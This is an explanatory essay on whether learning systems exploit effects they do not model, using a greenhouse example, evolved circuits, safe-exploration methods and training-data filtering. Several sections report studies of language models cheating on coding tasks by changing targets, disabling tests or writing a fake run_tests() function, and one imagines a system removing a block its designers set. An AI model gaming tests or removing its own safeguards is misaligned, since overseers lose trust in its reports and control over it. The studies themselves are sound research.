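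None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. By generation 3,500 the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and by about generation 4,100 its occasional errors had disappeared. Thompson ran the search for 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 tests of five seconds each, which took two to three weeks.

Thompson then held the outputs of as many cells constant as he could without changing the circuit's behaviour, and found that only 32 cells mattered. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet holding one of them constant severely degraded the circuit. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Designers of digital circuits normally exclude such effects, so a planner with the standard model of the chip would have predicted that those cells did nothing.

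### An oscillator that received radio signals

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe a later experiment with ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. The goal was a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates its own steady signal. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, coming within 1% of the target frequency.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, and these signals stayed steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement to pass as the circuits' own output. The circuits picked up the signals with parts that were not designed to receive them, using the board's printed tracks as an aerial connected to an open switch that should have carried almost no current.

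Other circuits depended on their surroundings in equally unplanned ways. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because current escaped to ground through it. Some stopped oscillating when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

Bird and Layzell argue that evolving a new kind of sensor in a simulation is practically impossible, because the programmer has to decide in advance which parts of the environment can affect the device. The argument should apply to actuators too. An engineer who simulates the greenhouse has to decide which objects the water can reach, whereas in the real building it reaches whatever is below the pipe. But the radio circuits acquired an unplanned input, so they are only indirect evidence about unplanned outputs.

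### What blind search shows about ignorance

The hardware searches are strong counterexamples to the claim that an optimizer cannot use what it does not model. Neither evolutionary algorithm contained a world model. Thompson's stored bit strings and their scores, and it produced a circuit that he could not fully explain. The claim can therefore hold only for planners that search inside their models.

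However, these searches needed many trials, and the trials were quick and safe. If each test in the greenhouse took one minute, 250,000 tests would take about six months. Thompson could run his search unattended because no arrangement of the cells could damage the chip. A search that flooded a real cupboard might have to stop after a few tests.

The effects were also local. Thompson's circuit worked perfectly only within the 10 °C temperature range in which it evolved. When he loaded it onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and the population needed another 100 generations to recover. Replacing the transistors in Layzell's oscillators with nominally identical ones changed their frequency by as much as 30%. An optimizer learns little about other places from a strategy found this way, but a greenhouse controller only has to work in its own greenhouse.

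The score mattered most. There are 2^1800 possible strings, or about 10^542, so 250,000 tests could succeed only because small improvements raised the score slightly. In earlier attempts, which failed, Thompson scored a circuit only by whether its voltage was above or below a threshold. Layzell similarly had to reward a strong output even when it was only noise, because rewarding oscillation alone gave the search nothing to start from.

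In the greenhouse, the controller earns reward for cooling at every step, but flooding the cupboard at dawn so that the lamps fail before noon earns reward only hours later. An optimal learner that tries everything would eventually find this plan, but the controller that explores at random would in practice never hold the valve open long enough at dawn. A planner whose model included the cupboard and the lamps could find the plan without trying it. Ignorance therefore gives some protection against harmful plans that are rewarded only at the end, but almost none against those rewarded at every step.

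### New uses of an actuator and faulty scores

Surprising strategies can come from a new use of an actuator or from a score that rewards the wrong thing. In another of Lehman and colleagues' cases, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them by their average speed over the ground. He hoped they would walk, but they evolved to be tall and fall over, which was fast enough to score well and involved no new use of their joints. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

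Researchers used a search to collect as many ways as possible for a robot arm to move a small box around a table. They then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, expecting the arm only to push the box. The search instead found movements that struck the box against the gripper at just the right angle to force the fingers open, so that they held the box firmly. The score worked as intended, since the researchers wanted varied movements, and the search found a new way for the arm to grip.

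| Case | New use of an actuator? | Would a better score prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Creatures that fall over | No | Yes, by waiting until they settle |
| Aircraft brakes | No, only far too much force | Yes, by calculating the stress correctly |
| Five-in-a-row | Yes, a move that crashes the opponent | Yes, by not counting crashes as wins |
| Radio circuits | Yes, tracks that act as an aerial | Yes, by not rewarding noise |
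| Riding on boxes | Yes, pushing while holding the box underfoot | No, because the seekers did find the hiders |
| Disabled gripper | Yes, forcing the fingers open | No, because the arm did move the box |
| Thompson's circuit | Yes, cells that act without a wire | No, because it did tell the tones apart |

The radio case shows that correcting a score can have a cost, because rewarding noise was also what got the search started.

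The gripper result also weakens a simple version of the action limit. The researchers removed an ability by disabling its actuator, but the remaining motors restored it. In the greenhouse, disconnecting the valve keeps the cupboard dry only if nothing else the controller operates can release water. If the building has fire sprinklers that open when the air gets hot enough, the controller can already release water by running the heater.

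### Language models that learn to cheat on tests

Most of the recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning on language models, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In coding tasks, a program usually scores each attempt by running tests, which a model can sometimes pass without solving the problem.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model cheats to earn its reward in a small arithmetic game. The model has to combine a set of numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It can edit both the file that contains the problem and the file that contains the test, so it can earn the reward by solving the problem, by changing the target to a number it can reach, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. A separate check, hidden from training, showed which answers were correct.

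With reinforcement learning alone, two of the eight models learned to cheat. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, cheated on about 60% of problems, always by changing the target. The other six models got better at the arithmetic instead. Khalifa and colleagues then took models that had not cheated and, before reinforcement learning, trained them on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model. About 1.2% of these examples, fewer than 200, happened to contain cheating.

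After that preparation, Qwen2.5-7B learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning and eventually cheated on 96% of problems, almost always by disabling the test. Llama3.1-8B still hardly ever cheated, and two smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time. But the smaller Llama model cheated about 80% of the time in a later experiment where at least 5% of its examples contained cheating.

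These results suggest that ignorance offers some protection. During training, six models did not find an available strategy that would have increased their reward, although they had probably read plenty of code that tests other code. A few examples then removed most of that protection in some of the models. Khalifa and colleagues tested only one small game, but they cite three 2025 studies that documented this kind of tampering in the training of production models.

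*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied when cheating takes over, using 325 training runs of two Qwen3 models and more than 19 million attempts at programming problems. In most runs, the instructions said that a function called run_tests() would check the answer, but did not show the function's code. A model could write its own version that approved any answer and earn the same reward as for a correct solution.

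Deng and colleagues recorded the first training step at which at least half of the attempts cheated. Models that cheated more often before training did not necessarily reach that point sooner. Making more attempts per problem could make that happen sooner, probably because a rare trick was more likely to appear and be rewarded. If one attempt in 1,000 uses a trick, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1.6% in 16 attempts and 6.2% in 64. Starting with easy problems also tended to speed up cheating, possibly because few honest solutions to the hard problems were left to compete with it.

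The researchers also built a small simulator that tracks, for each problem, the probabilities that the model answers correctly, cheats or does something else. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, and it predicted when cheating would take over in the larger one with a typical error of 11%. Using it to order the problems delayed that point by 97% on average compared with four standard orderings. But they had planted the loopholes and knew how to detect them. A developer who has not noticed a loophole cannot label the attempts that use it, so this kind of forecast would not cover it.

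These are mainly faulty scores, by the distinction above. The models cheated by writing code, which they were supposed to do, and a better test would have stopped them. They also started with broad knowledge of programming. The studies are therefore weaker evidence than the evolved circuits on whether a search can discover an effect that nothing in the system represents. They also show that training can make a strategy dominant even when it was very rare at the start.

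Models can keep gaming their tasks after training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested leading models on coding and other tasks and found that all of them exploited flaws in their instructions or scoring, Grok 4 most often and the Claude models least. It also found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased how often models did this.

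A model with fixed weights can also learn a trick while in use. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on text games that contained deliberate loopholes. When the models kept a memory from one game to the next, cheating emerged as they played and tended to recur once it had started. Telling the models to obey the rules reduced cheating but did not stop it.

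## How far exploration can be made safe

Thompson's search could not damage its chip, but a greenhouse controller that tries out a real valve can flood a cupboard. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let a system learn what an actuator does without causing its worst effects. Each method relies on something people supply before learning starts, such as a sensor, a model, a policy they already trust or a person to ask.

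On an afternoon that starts at 26 °C, nine minutes of water cool the greenhouse to 21.5 °C, and a tenth minute floods the cupboard. Safe exploration works here if the controller learns to use those nine minutes without ever running the water for ten.

### A budget for harm

Constrained reinforcement learning gives a system a cost c at each step as well as a reward r. Designers set a budget d, and the system looks for the policy that solves

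maximise E[Σ γ^t r_t] subject to E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d,

where E is the expected value and γ, a number just below 1, makes later steps count for less. In the greenhouse, c could be 1 for each flood and d could be 0. Something has to measure c, so the engineer must put a water sensor in the cupboard. Without a sensor the recorded cost is always 0, and every policy satisfies the constraint.

A common method turns the cost into a penalty. The system maximises reward minus λ times cost, and λ rises for as long as the measured cost exceeds the budget. Suppose λ starts at 0 and rises by 1 after each flood, and cooling the room to 20 °C earns 5.5 points more than stopping after nine minutes. The controller then floods the cupboard on six afternoons before the penalty outweighs the gain. Starting λ at 100 would prevent the repeats, but the controller would still need one flood to learn that a tenth minute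 of water causes flooding.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven constrained methods on eight simulated tasks, such as steering between hazards or walking on six legs while keeping some feet off the ground. Each method trained for 500 million steps. A final policy counted as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25, so a policy could pass with zero cost in nine episodes and a cost of 240 in the tenth. The table shows on how many of the eight tasks the final policy was safe.

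| Method | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, which ignores cost | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| P3O, which raises a penalty after violations | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| FOCOPS, which limits the size of each policy update | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| PPOPID, which adjusts λ more smoothly | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| PPOLag, which adjusts λ as described above | 7 | 8 | 8 |

PPOLag had the best safety record but did not reach high rewards. Tightening its budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward far more than loosening it to 35 increased it, which gives designers a reason to choose a loose budget.

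These figures describe only the end of training. Tomilin and colleagues also tracked P3O, FOCOPS, PPOPID and PPOLag during training on the easiest level. In a task where a simulated humanoid must keep to a speed limit, P3O, PPOPID and PPOLag went over budget during training, although all four methods were within it at the end. P3O's average excess over the whole of training on that task was larger than the budget itself. In two navigation tasks, all four methods violated the constraint noticeably. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to the agent having to discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it.

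*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a barrier function, which marks off a set of states the system should not leave, and gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe. Its method still violated the limits during training, though much less often in later stages. Stricter limits led to more violations.

A designer could do all the training in a simulator, where violations damage nothing, and install only the final policy, provided that the simulator included the cupboard.

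### Blocking actions with a model

A shield is a program that sits between a policy and its actuators. Before each action, it uses a model to check whether the action could lead to a forbidden state, and if so, it replaces the action with a safe one. Engineers call a shield verified when they have proved that no sequence of permitted actions reaches a forbidden state in the model.

In the greenhouse, the engineer has to supply a model of the water. If the valve releases ten litres a minute and the cupboard floods at 100 litres, the shield lets the water run for nine minutes. The shield also has to look far enough ahead. If the valve takes two minutes to close and runs at full flow until then, the shield must order it shut after seven minutes, because an order after eight would flood the cupboard.

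The proof applies to the model, which may differ from the building. If a plumber fits a valve that releases 15 litres a minute, the cupboard floods in under seven minutes, but the shield still allows nine minutes.

A controller that learns behind a shield never experiences a flood, so it doesn't learn which actions cause one. It does learn that the valve cools the room, and on a hot afternoon it would choose twelve minutes of water if the shield let it. If somebody removes the shield, the cupboard floods on the next hot afternoon. Designers can reduce this risk by giving the controller a small penalty for each blocked action. The penalty would teach it to stop at nine minutes without any water reaching the cupboard, although it still wouldn't predict the flood.

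*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) notes that related methods called safety filters, which check a planner's actions against a rough model, are not guaranteed to find the best policy.

### Expanding from what is already safe

Safe-set methods can work without a full model. They start from a few actions known to be safe and try a new one only if the measurements so far imply that it is safe too. SafeOpt, an example from 2015, fits a statistical model to noisy measurements to get a range of plausible outcomes for each untried action. It tries an action only if the worst outcome in that range is acceptable.

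In a version without noise, the engineer puts a depth gauge in the cupboard, where 10 mm of water counts as a flood. She knows that opening the valve for two minutes is safe and that each extra minute raises the water by at most 2 mm.

| Opening tried | Depth measured | Longest opening now known to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1 mm | 6 minutes |
| 6 minutes | 4 mm | 8 minutes |
| 8 minutes | 7 mm | 9 minutes |
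| 9 minutes | 8.5 mm | 9 minutes |

After four afternoons the controller has found the nine-minute limit, and the cupboard has never held more than 8.5 mm of water. But the method depends on the 2 mm figure. If a trench beside the cupboard held the water back for five minutes and then overflowed, the level could jump by 12 mm in one minute, and the six-minute test would cause a flood.

Wendl and colleagues report that methods in the SafeOpt family have worked on real systems, but that they handle only a few parameters and usually ignore how one step affects the next. The valve is an easy case because it has a single parameter, the minutes of water per afternoon.

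*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) tests a safe-set method, Colsafe-MDP, on a longer problem in which an agent crosses a map of Martian terrain. Colsafe-MDP certified 1,979 states as safe without violating the safety limit. A rival method, SNO-MDP-ES2, certified 674 and violated the limit once while exploring. Colsafe-MDP's final policies also earned a higher mean reward, 0.981 compared with 0.567.

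Cohen and colleagues describe a reversibility method in which the agent takes only actions that will probably let it return to its current state. The rule forbids all other actions however large the reward, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh a side-effect penalty. Running the water for one minute is allowed because the heater can restore the lost half degree, but running it for ten minutes is forbidden if a flood would destroy the switchboard.

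Like the reachability penalty, this rule protects the cupboard only if the controller's world model includes the cupboard. Designers also have to decide what counts as undoing an action. Under a literal reading, the controller could never open the valve, because water that has gone down the drain does not return to the main. The rule would allow the controller to flood the cupboard if paying £200 to dry it counted as undoing the damage.

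### A race car with a cautious fallback

Wendl and colleagues tested their method, SOOPER, in simulation and on a physical remote-controlled race car. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, and it received commands 60 times a second. The car started with a cautious policy trained in a simulator.

SOOPER learns a world model from the car's own runs. The model consists of several neural networks, and the amount by which they disagree serves as a measure of uncertainty. At each step, a second policy, which is still learning, proposes an action. SOOPER carries it out only if

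(cost so far) + γ^t × (predicted further cost) < d,

where the predicted cost assumes that the car takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. The prediction includes an extra charge for uncertainty, so an action with poorly understood effects looks expensive. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over.

The learning policy trains on imagined runs inside the world model, where it can take risks without endangering the real vehicle. It earns a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. An imagined run ends as soon as the cautious policy would have had to step in, and the learning policy is credited with a low estimate of what the cautious policy would have earned from there. It therefore gets more reward by finding routes that are safe and faster than the cautious policy's.

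The researchers repeated the experiment five times. The car stayed within its safety limit throughout learning and ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy. This is good evidence that a machine can improve on real hardware without first doing damage, though it comes from one car on one short course.

Wendl and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode. The proof assumes, among other things, that the cautious policy stays within the budget from the car's starting positions and that the designers know limits on how sharply the car's motion and costs can change.

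In the greenhouse, the old heater controller, which never opens the valve, could serve as the cautious policy. Suppose a flood counts as 1 unit of harm and the limit is 0.1 per afternoon. After eight minutes of water, the model estimates a 0.02 chance that one more minute will cause a flood, and the penalty for uncertainty adds 0.05. The total of 0.07 is under the limit, so the valve stays open. A minute later the figures are 0.06 and 0.08, which total 0.14, so the heater controller takes over and shuts the valve.

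A budget of 0.1 is much too loose for a flood that destroys the switchboard. If the controller used all of it every day, a flood at some point in a 100-day summer would be almost certain. Keeping the chance for the whole summer below 1% would take a budget of about 0.0001 a day. Wendl and colleagues leave two problems for future work, which are limiting the probability of reaching particular states and learning from a single run without resets. SOOPER learns in separate runs, each with a fresh start, which would not be possible after a flood ruined the switchboard.

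### Letting a mentor explore

A mentor who already knows how to behave safely can replace the sensor and the model. Mentee, the agent Cohen and colleagues tested on a grid of traps, starts with probabilities for the possible environments and for the mentor's possible policies, and it updates both as it observes. It usually takes the action with the highest expected reward, but when it explores, the mentor chooses the action.

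The probability that Mentee defers at a given step is

Σ_m Σ_k [1 / (m²(m + 1))] × min(1, (η/m) × V_{m,k}).

Here V_{m,k} is the amount of information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of guidance. It is larger when the guidance is likely to change Mentee's probabilities more. k runs from 0 to m − 1, and designers set η to make deferral more or less frequent. The weights in square brackets add up to 1, so the total is a valid probability. Including values from recent steps lets the mentor stay in charge for m steps in a row.

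Cohen and colleagues prove two results about Mentee, provided its planning horizon does not keep growing. With probability 1, its chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero, and its value eventually at least matches the mentor's. The chance of deferring falls to zero because, if it kept returning to some fixed level, Mentee would gain information forever, but its starting probabilities leave only a finite amount to gain. By the time deferral fades, Mentee can accurately predict what the mentor's policy would earn, so it would notice if its own policy earned less.

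The mentor does not have to be good at the task. In the grid experiment, the mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps and ended up earning more reward than the mentor did.

Suppose Mentee's mentor in the greenhouse is a gardener who never leaves the valve open for more than eight minutes. By watching him, Mentee learns that the valve cools the room by half a degree a minute. Mentee defers to him less over time, and nothing it has seen suggests that leaving the valve open longer would do anything but cool the room further. It eventually opens the valve for twelve minutes and floods the cupboard. Cohen and colleagues claim only that Mentee's exploration is safe, and they warn that poor generalisation could still lead to disaster when it acts on what it has learned.

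They also compare deferral with letting a person veto dangerous actions, and consider the veto better if the person can recognise danger as it develops. A mentor may avoid a dangerous plan simply because it would never occur to him, and then fail to recognise it when a machine begins to carry it out. The gardener would never set off the fire sprinklers by running the heater on a hot day, but he might see no reason to stop a controller that had just turned the heater up.

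### Staying within what the mentor has done

An agent could avoid Mentee's mistake by taking only actions that it has seen the mentor take in the same state. According to Cohen and colleagues, the agent in Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) works this way. Kosoy considers a finite set of possible environments, each with finitely many states, and handles traps by adding an advisor to whom the agent can delegate actions. If the advisor always has some chance of picking the best action, the agent's regret stays bounded.

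The method requires the state to include everything that matters. Suppose the controller's state is only the temperature. On one afternoon the gardener opens the valve for eight minutes and cools the room from 26 °C to 22 °C. On another he opens it for eight minutes and cools the room from 24 °C to 20 °C. The agent has seen him open the valve at every temperature from 26 °C down to 20.5 °C, so on the next hot afternoon it strings these actions together, runs the water for twelve minutes and floods the cupboard. Adding the time the valve has been open to the state would prevent this, but the engineer would have to know that it matters.

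*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops the requirement for a finite list of states. Its agent takes world models in order of probability, most probable first, until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold β. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. It defers to a mentor when the mentor's estimated reward is sufficiently higher than this worst-case reward, or when every policy has a worst-case reward of zero.

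For example, suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.90 to a model in which the valve only cools the room, 0.06 to one in which every reward is zero forever once the water has run for ten minutes, and 0.04 to others. With β at 0.80, the agent considers only the harmless model and runs the valve for twelve minutes. With β at 0.95, it considers the first two models. The worst-case value of running the water for a tenth minute is then zero, so the agent stops at nine. Both models predict the same readings for nine-minute openings, so experience with the valve never makes the second model less probable relative to the first, and the agent keeps stopping at nine minutes.

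The proof generalises this example. For any event E of limited computational complexity, the agent's set of models includes one that matches the real world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. While that model stays among those the agent considers, the agent will not be the one to cause E for the first time. Cohen and Hutter show that the probability of its ever doing so is at most

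(1 − β) / w_E,

where w_E is the probability that the agent gave this model at the start. As with Mentee, deferral fades to zero and the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor.

This agent could protect the cupboard without a flood sensor and without being told what a flood is. Its record of its own actions shows how long the valve has been open, so if the gardener never leaves it open for ten minutes in a row, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never will either. The protection ends if the gardener once runs the water for ten minutes while the cupboard is empty for repairs, because the action then has a precedent and the agent has seen no harm follow from it.

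The agent can still improve on its mentor within these limits. In Cohen and Hutter's example, a mentor tosses a coin to choose between two buttons, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the other 1/2. The agent learns to press the better button more than half the time.

The guarantee is hard to achieve in practice. If w_E is one in a million, β must be 0.99999999 to bring the bound down to 1%, and the agent must then plan for the worst of an enormous number of models. A long period of guidance beforehand would help by raising the true model's initial probability. Cohen and Hutter say the method is practical only when the set of models is very simple.

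### How often the agent has to ask

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how much help an agent needs to avoid catastrophe. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs. Small risks add up quickly, so a 99.9% chance of safety per round gives about a 90% chance of staying safe for 100 rounds but less than 1% for 5,000.

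"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that, in general, an algorithm either keeps consulting a mentor at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn if mistakes did no lasting harm. In that case, an agent's regret and its rate of asking can both fall towards zero over time.

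If the gardener always shuts the valve after a fixed number of minutes between 1 and 64, six well-chosen questions are enough to find the number. If he decides by the smell of damp in the corridor, which the controller cannot detect, questions about temperatures and minutes will never reveal his rule. The controller then has to keep asking or risk a flood, and the company may find it cheaper to leave the valve to the gardener.

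### What the controller learns about the flood

All these methods are meant to let the controller use the valve, and each controller that uses it learns that water cools the room. The methods differ in whether the controller also learns about the flood, and this determines how it behaves if somebody later removes the safeguard.

| Safeguard | What the controller learns about floods | After somebody removes the safeguard |
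|---|---|---|
| Cost budget | That a tenth minute has a cost, after at least one flood | A frozen policy stops at nine minutes, but one that keeps learning drifts back to twelve |
| Shield, no penalty for blocked actions | Nothing | Twelve minutes |
| Safe set with a depth gauge | How the water rises, up to nine minutes | Twelve minutes, even if it predicts the flood |
| Rule of worst-case planning | Nothing, but it allows for a possible disaster | Twelve minutes |

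Safe exploration therefore teaches the controller what the actuator does, but may leave it ignorant of the harm. Someone relying on the controller's ignorance for safety would want the opposite. The cupboard stays dry because people supplied a sensor, a model or an example, and a rule uses it to limit the controller's actions.

The worst-case planner comes closest to being safe because of its limited knowledge. It stops at nine minutes even though it has no data on floods. The earlier planner, which treated all outcomes of an untried action as equally likely, had equally limited knowledge but opened the valve whenever the room was hot enough. The two behaved differently because their designers gave them different rules for handling outcomes they could not predict.

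A safeguard that is separate from the controller can also be left behind. If the company copies the trained controller to a second greenhouse, the copy includes the learned skill with the valve but not the depth gauge, the shield or the gardener.

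## Whether a system can be kept ignorant by design

When a company copies a greenhouse controller to a second building, the shield and the depth gauge stay in the first, but the copy is as ignorant as the original. This makes ignorance attractive as a safeguard, and several researchers have proposed designing it into systems.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes boxing, which restricts the channels through which a system can affect the world, from stunting, which restricts its abilities or the information it gets. Leaving the valve disconnected is boxing, and training the controller without data about water is stunting. In 2015 Eric Drexler proposed a more constructive version, in which developers first produce a learner with as little content as possible, then give it only the specialised knowledge its task requires. An engineer who wanted such a learner to use a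 valve would have to both connect the valve and teach the learner about water, so she would have two occasions to think about the cupboard.

*Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a stricter design, which stops a system from modelling some part of reality, or allows it only a crude model, however much it learns about everything else. A system that can examine and change itself should also not want to model the excluded part. One example is the "behaviorist genie". *Task-directed AGI*, a page on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, defines this as a system that carries out limited orders and understands the material world very well, perhaps well enough to invent nanotechnology, but hardly models human minds.

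### Facts that give each other away

Yudkowsky himself raises the main objection. Most facts bear on many others, so it is hard to see how a system could predict the rest of the world well without knowing what is in one person's basement. He expects many simple designs to produce something that plays the role of a model of the basement, even if it technically isn't one. If the electrical cupboard supplies the heater, the greenhouse has the same problem, because a controller has to track floods in some form to predict temperatures hours ahead.

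His other example is a mathematician who must never know whether 333 is prime. The mathematician could not add up the digits, because 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 shows that 333 is divisible by nine. Multiplying 3 by (100 + 10 + 1) would also reveal the answer.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this kind of inference by training a language model further on only the distances between an unnamed city and other, known cities. The model could then say that the city was Paris and use that fact to answer other questions, although no single document contained it. The distances together identify the city because only a place near Paris is about 340 km from London, 880 km from Berlin and 1,050 km from Madrid.

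Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, give a rough measure of how much a model can still learn about what was filtered out of its training data. They trained models to fill in gaps in protein sequences, with and without proteins from viruses, and asked them to rank mutations by their effects. As the unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation between their rankings and laboratory results for viral proteins rose by 0.196. For models trained without proteins labelled as viral, it rose by 0.071, or 36% as much. Some non-viral relatives of the removed proteins were still in the training data, which probably helped the filtered models.

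The exclusion therefore leaked but still prevented most of the gain. This fits Yudkowsky's concession that most practical reasons for an exclusion require only that it be good enough. But that standard is demanding for the greenhouse, because the controller needs only to infer that water cools the room. It might do so from a few temperature readings taken after a gardener hosed down the floor.

Another objection applies only to very capable systems that can modify themselves. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* imagines a system whose designers have blocked it from thinking about distant, hostile AIs. The system notices the block and concludes that its designers probably added it to help, but it can't rule out that a hostile AI did, so it removes the block to check. The essay presents this as one scenario with obvious objections.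 A frozen greenhouse network cannot edit itself, so it would keep whatever gaps its training left.

### Systems without human models

AlphaGo's ignorance of psychology came from its training, but designers could also aim for such ignorance. Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for more work on AI systems that do not model people.

Kumar and Garrabrant ask the reader to imagine a powerful system that designs a city's transport network. People test it on invented cities, and its plans look good. If the system has no model of people, their approval of a plan is fairly strong evidence that the plan is good. If it can predict what people approve of, it may have found a plan that only looks good, and people have no test except looking at the plan. They compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers, whose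 marks become a less and less reliable measure of how well the student knows the subject.

They also worry about mistakes in building the system. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of the objective, the system pursues the opposite of what it should, which is less dangerous when the objective concerns puzzles than when it concerns what people want. Bugs could also turn a system that predicts people into one that deceives them, because "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space".

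That last claim is disputed. A police data analyst might train a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve. The model concerns human behaviour, but nobody would expect a small bug to make it plan a crime. In a later version of the argument, two systems are close if an overseer would find it hard to tell them apart. An overseer might be able to check that a system is thinking about physics and not about people, but it is much harder to check that a system thinking about people is trying to inform them and not manipulate them. This version is more convincing, and it is consistent with the analyst's example because the analyst's model is small enough to inspect.

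Designers who keep a system ignorant of people lose much of their ability to supervise its reasoning. A physics system can learn from results alone, since a simulation can mark its answers automatically. But to reward sound reasoning and penalise unsound reasoning, somebody has to judge each step, and the system can learn about the judge from those judgements. Without them, the system may reach its answers by a process that nobody understands. It isn't clear whether that risk is smaller than the risk of letting the system learn about people.

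Kumar and Garrabrant also acknowledge that it is hard to specify a useful task without referring to what people want, and that even an abstract task carries some information about whoever set it. For instance, a system could infer a little about the gardener from the choice of 20 °C as a target. Their most practical suggestion is to train systems in artificial worlds generated by a program, which are much less likely to produce human models than text and video made by people.

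In the comments on Arbital's page, one critic says that a genie that cannot predict its users must consult them on every medium- or long-term decision, which soon becomes impractical. The critic also doubts that a system could obey "do no harm" without predicting what its user would call harm. The reply is that designers could tell the genie to change as little as possible and to report any large effects it expects, so that people can check them. But people cannot check effects that the system fails to predict and report. In the greenhouse example, a controller that does not predict the flood would report twelve minutes of water and a cooler room, and the engineer would approve.

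A very capable system may not stay ignorant of people, either. If it has goals, it may seek more resources, which gives it a reason to study the outside world and the people in it. Supporters of the approach mostly accept this and propose using it only for a limited period.

### An agent that relies on a true fact

Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter designed an agent that becomes harmless by learning. The agent communicates with an operator in a sealed room, who gives it rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent values only the current episode's rewards. Anything it set in motion outside could affect its rewards only after the door had opened, when the episode was over. As its world model becomes more accurate, the agent learns that intervening in the outside world brings it no reward, so it has no reason to seek power there.

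Unlike a stunted system, which becomes less safe as it learns, this agent becomes safer. It is most dangerous early on, when it may still believe that outside events could earn it reward within the episode. The safeguard also works only as long as outside events really cannot do so. If somebody gave the agent a telephone that let it get rewards from outside before the door opened, a good learner would discover that too.

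The design removes a motive but does not prevent side effects. A greenhouse controller that valued only the next ten minutes would have no reason to flood the cupboard at dawn to put out the lamps at noon. On a hot afternoon it would still run the water for twelve minutes, because each minute of watering helps.

### Filtering what a language model reads

Developers can limit what a language model knows about a subject by removing that subject from its training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance*, using a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A filter searched every document for a list of technical terms. The strictest version removed any document with two or more of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the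 main training stage. In a milder version, a second program read the flagged documents from the final stage and restored some of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The standard test of this knowledge uses four-option multiple-choice questions, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore kept only questions that other models could not guess from the answers alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version the filtered models scored about as well as chance. On the multiple-choice version they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models whose knowledge had been suppressed after training. The filtered models had no clear loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. However, the models were weak, because training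 stopped once the unfiltered one got about half of the original questions right.

Removing whole documents is a crude filter, because a model can still learn a subject from fragments in the documents that remain. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, with medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the closest subject to keep. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the figure was about 1/30. One filtered model, asked about bone cysts, called them a type of bacteria. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam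 questions, slightly worse than normal on biology, and as well as normal on other subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds it more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Filtering probably wouldn't hide what the valve can do, because water turns up in recipes, weather reports, novels and gardening advice. Removing every hint that water cools things and damages electrical equipment would leave little text to train on. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also notes that some dangerous skills overlap heavily with useful ones, as attacking and defending computer systems do, and lists as unresolved whether dangerous abilities can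 emerge from harmless, filtered data.

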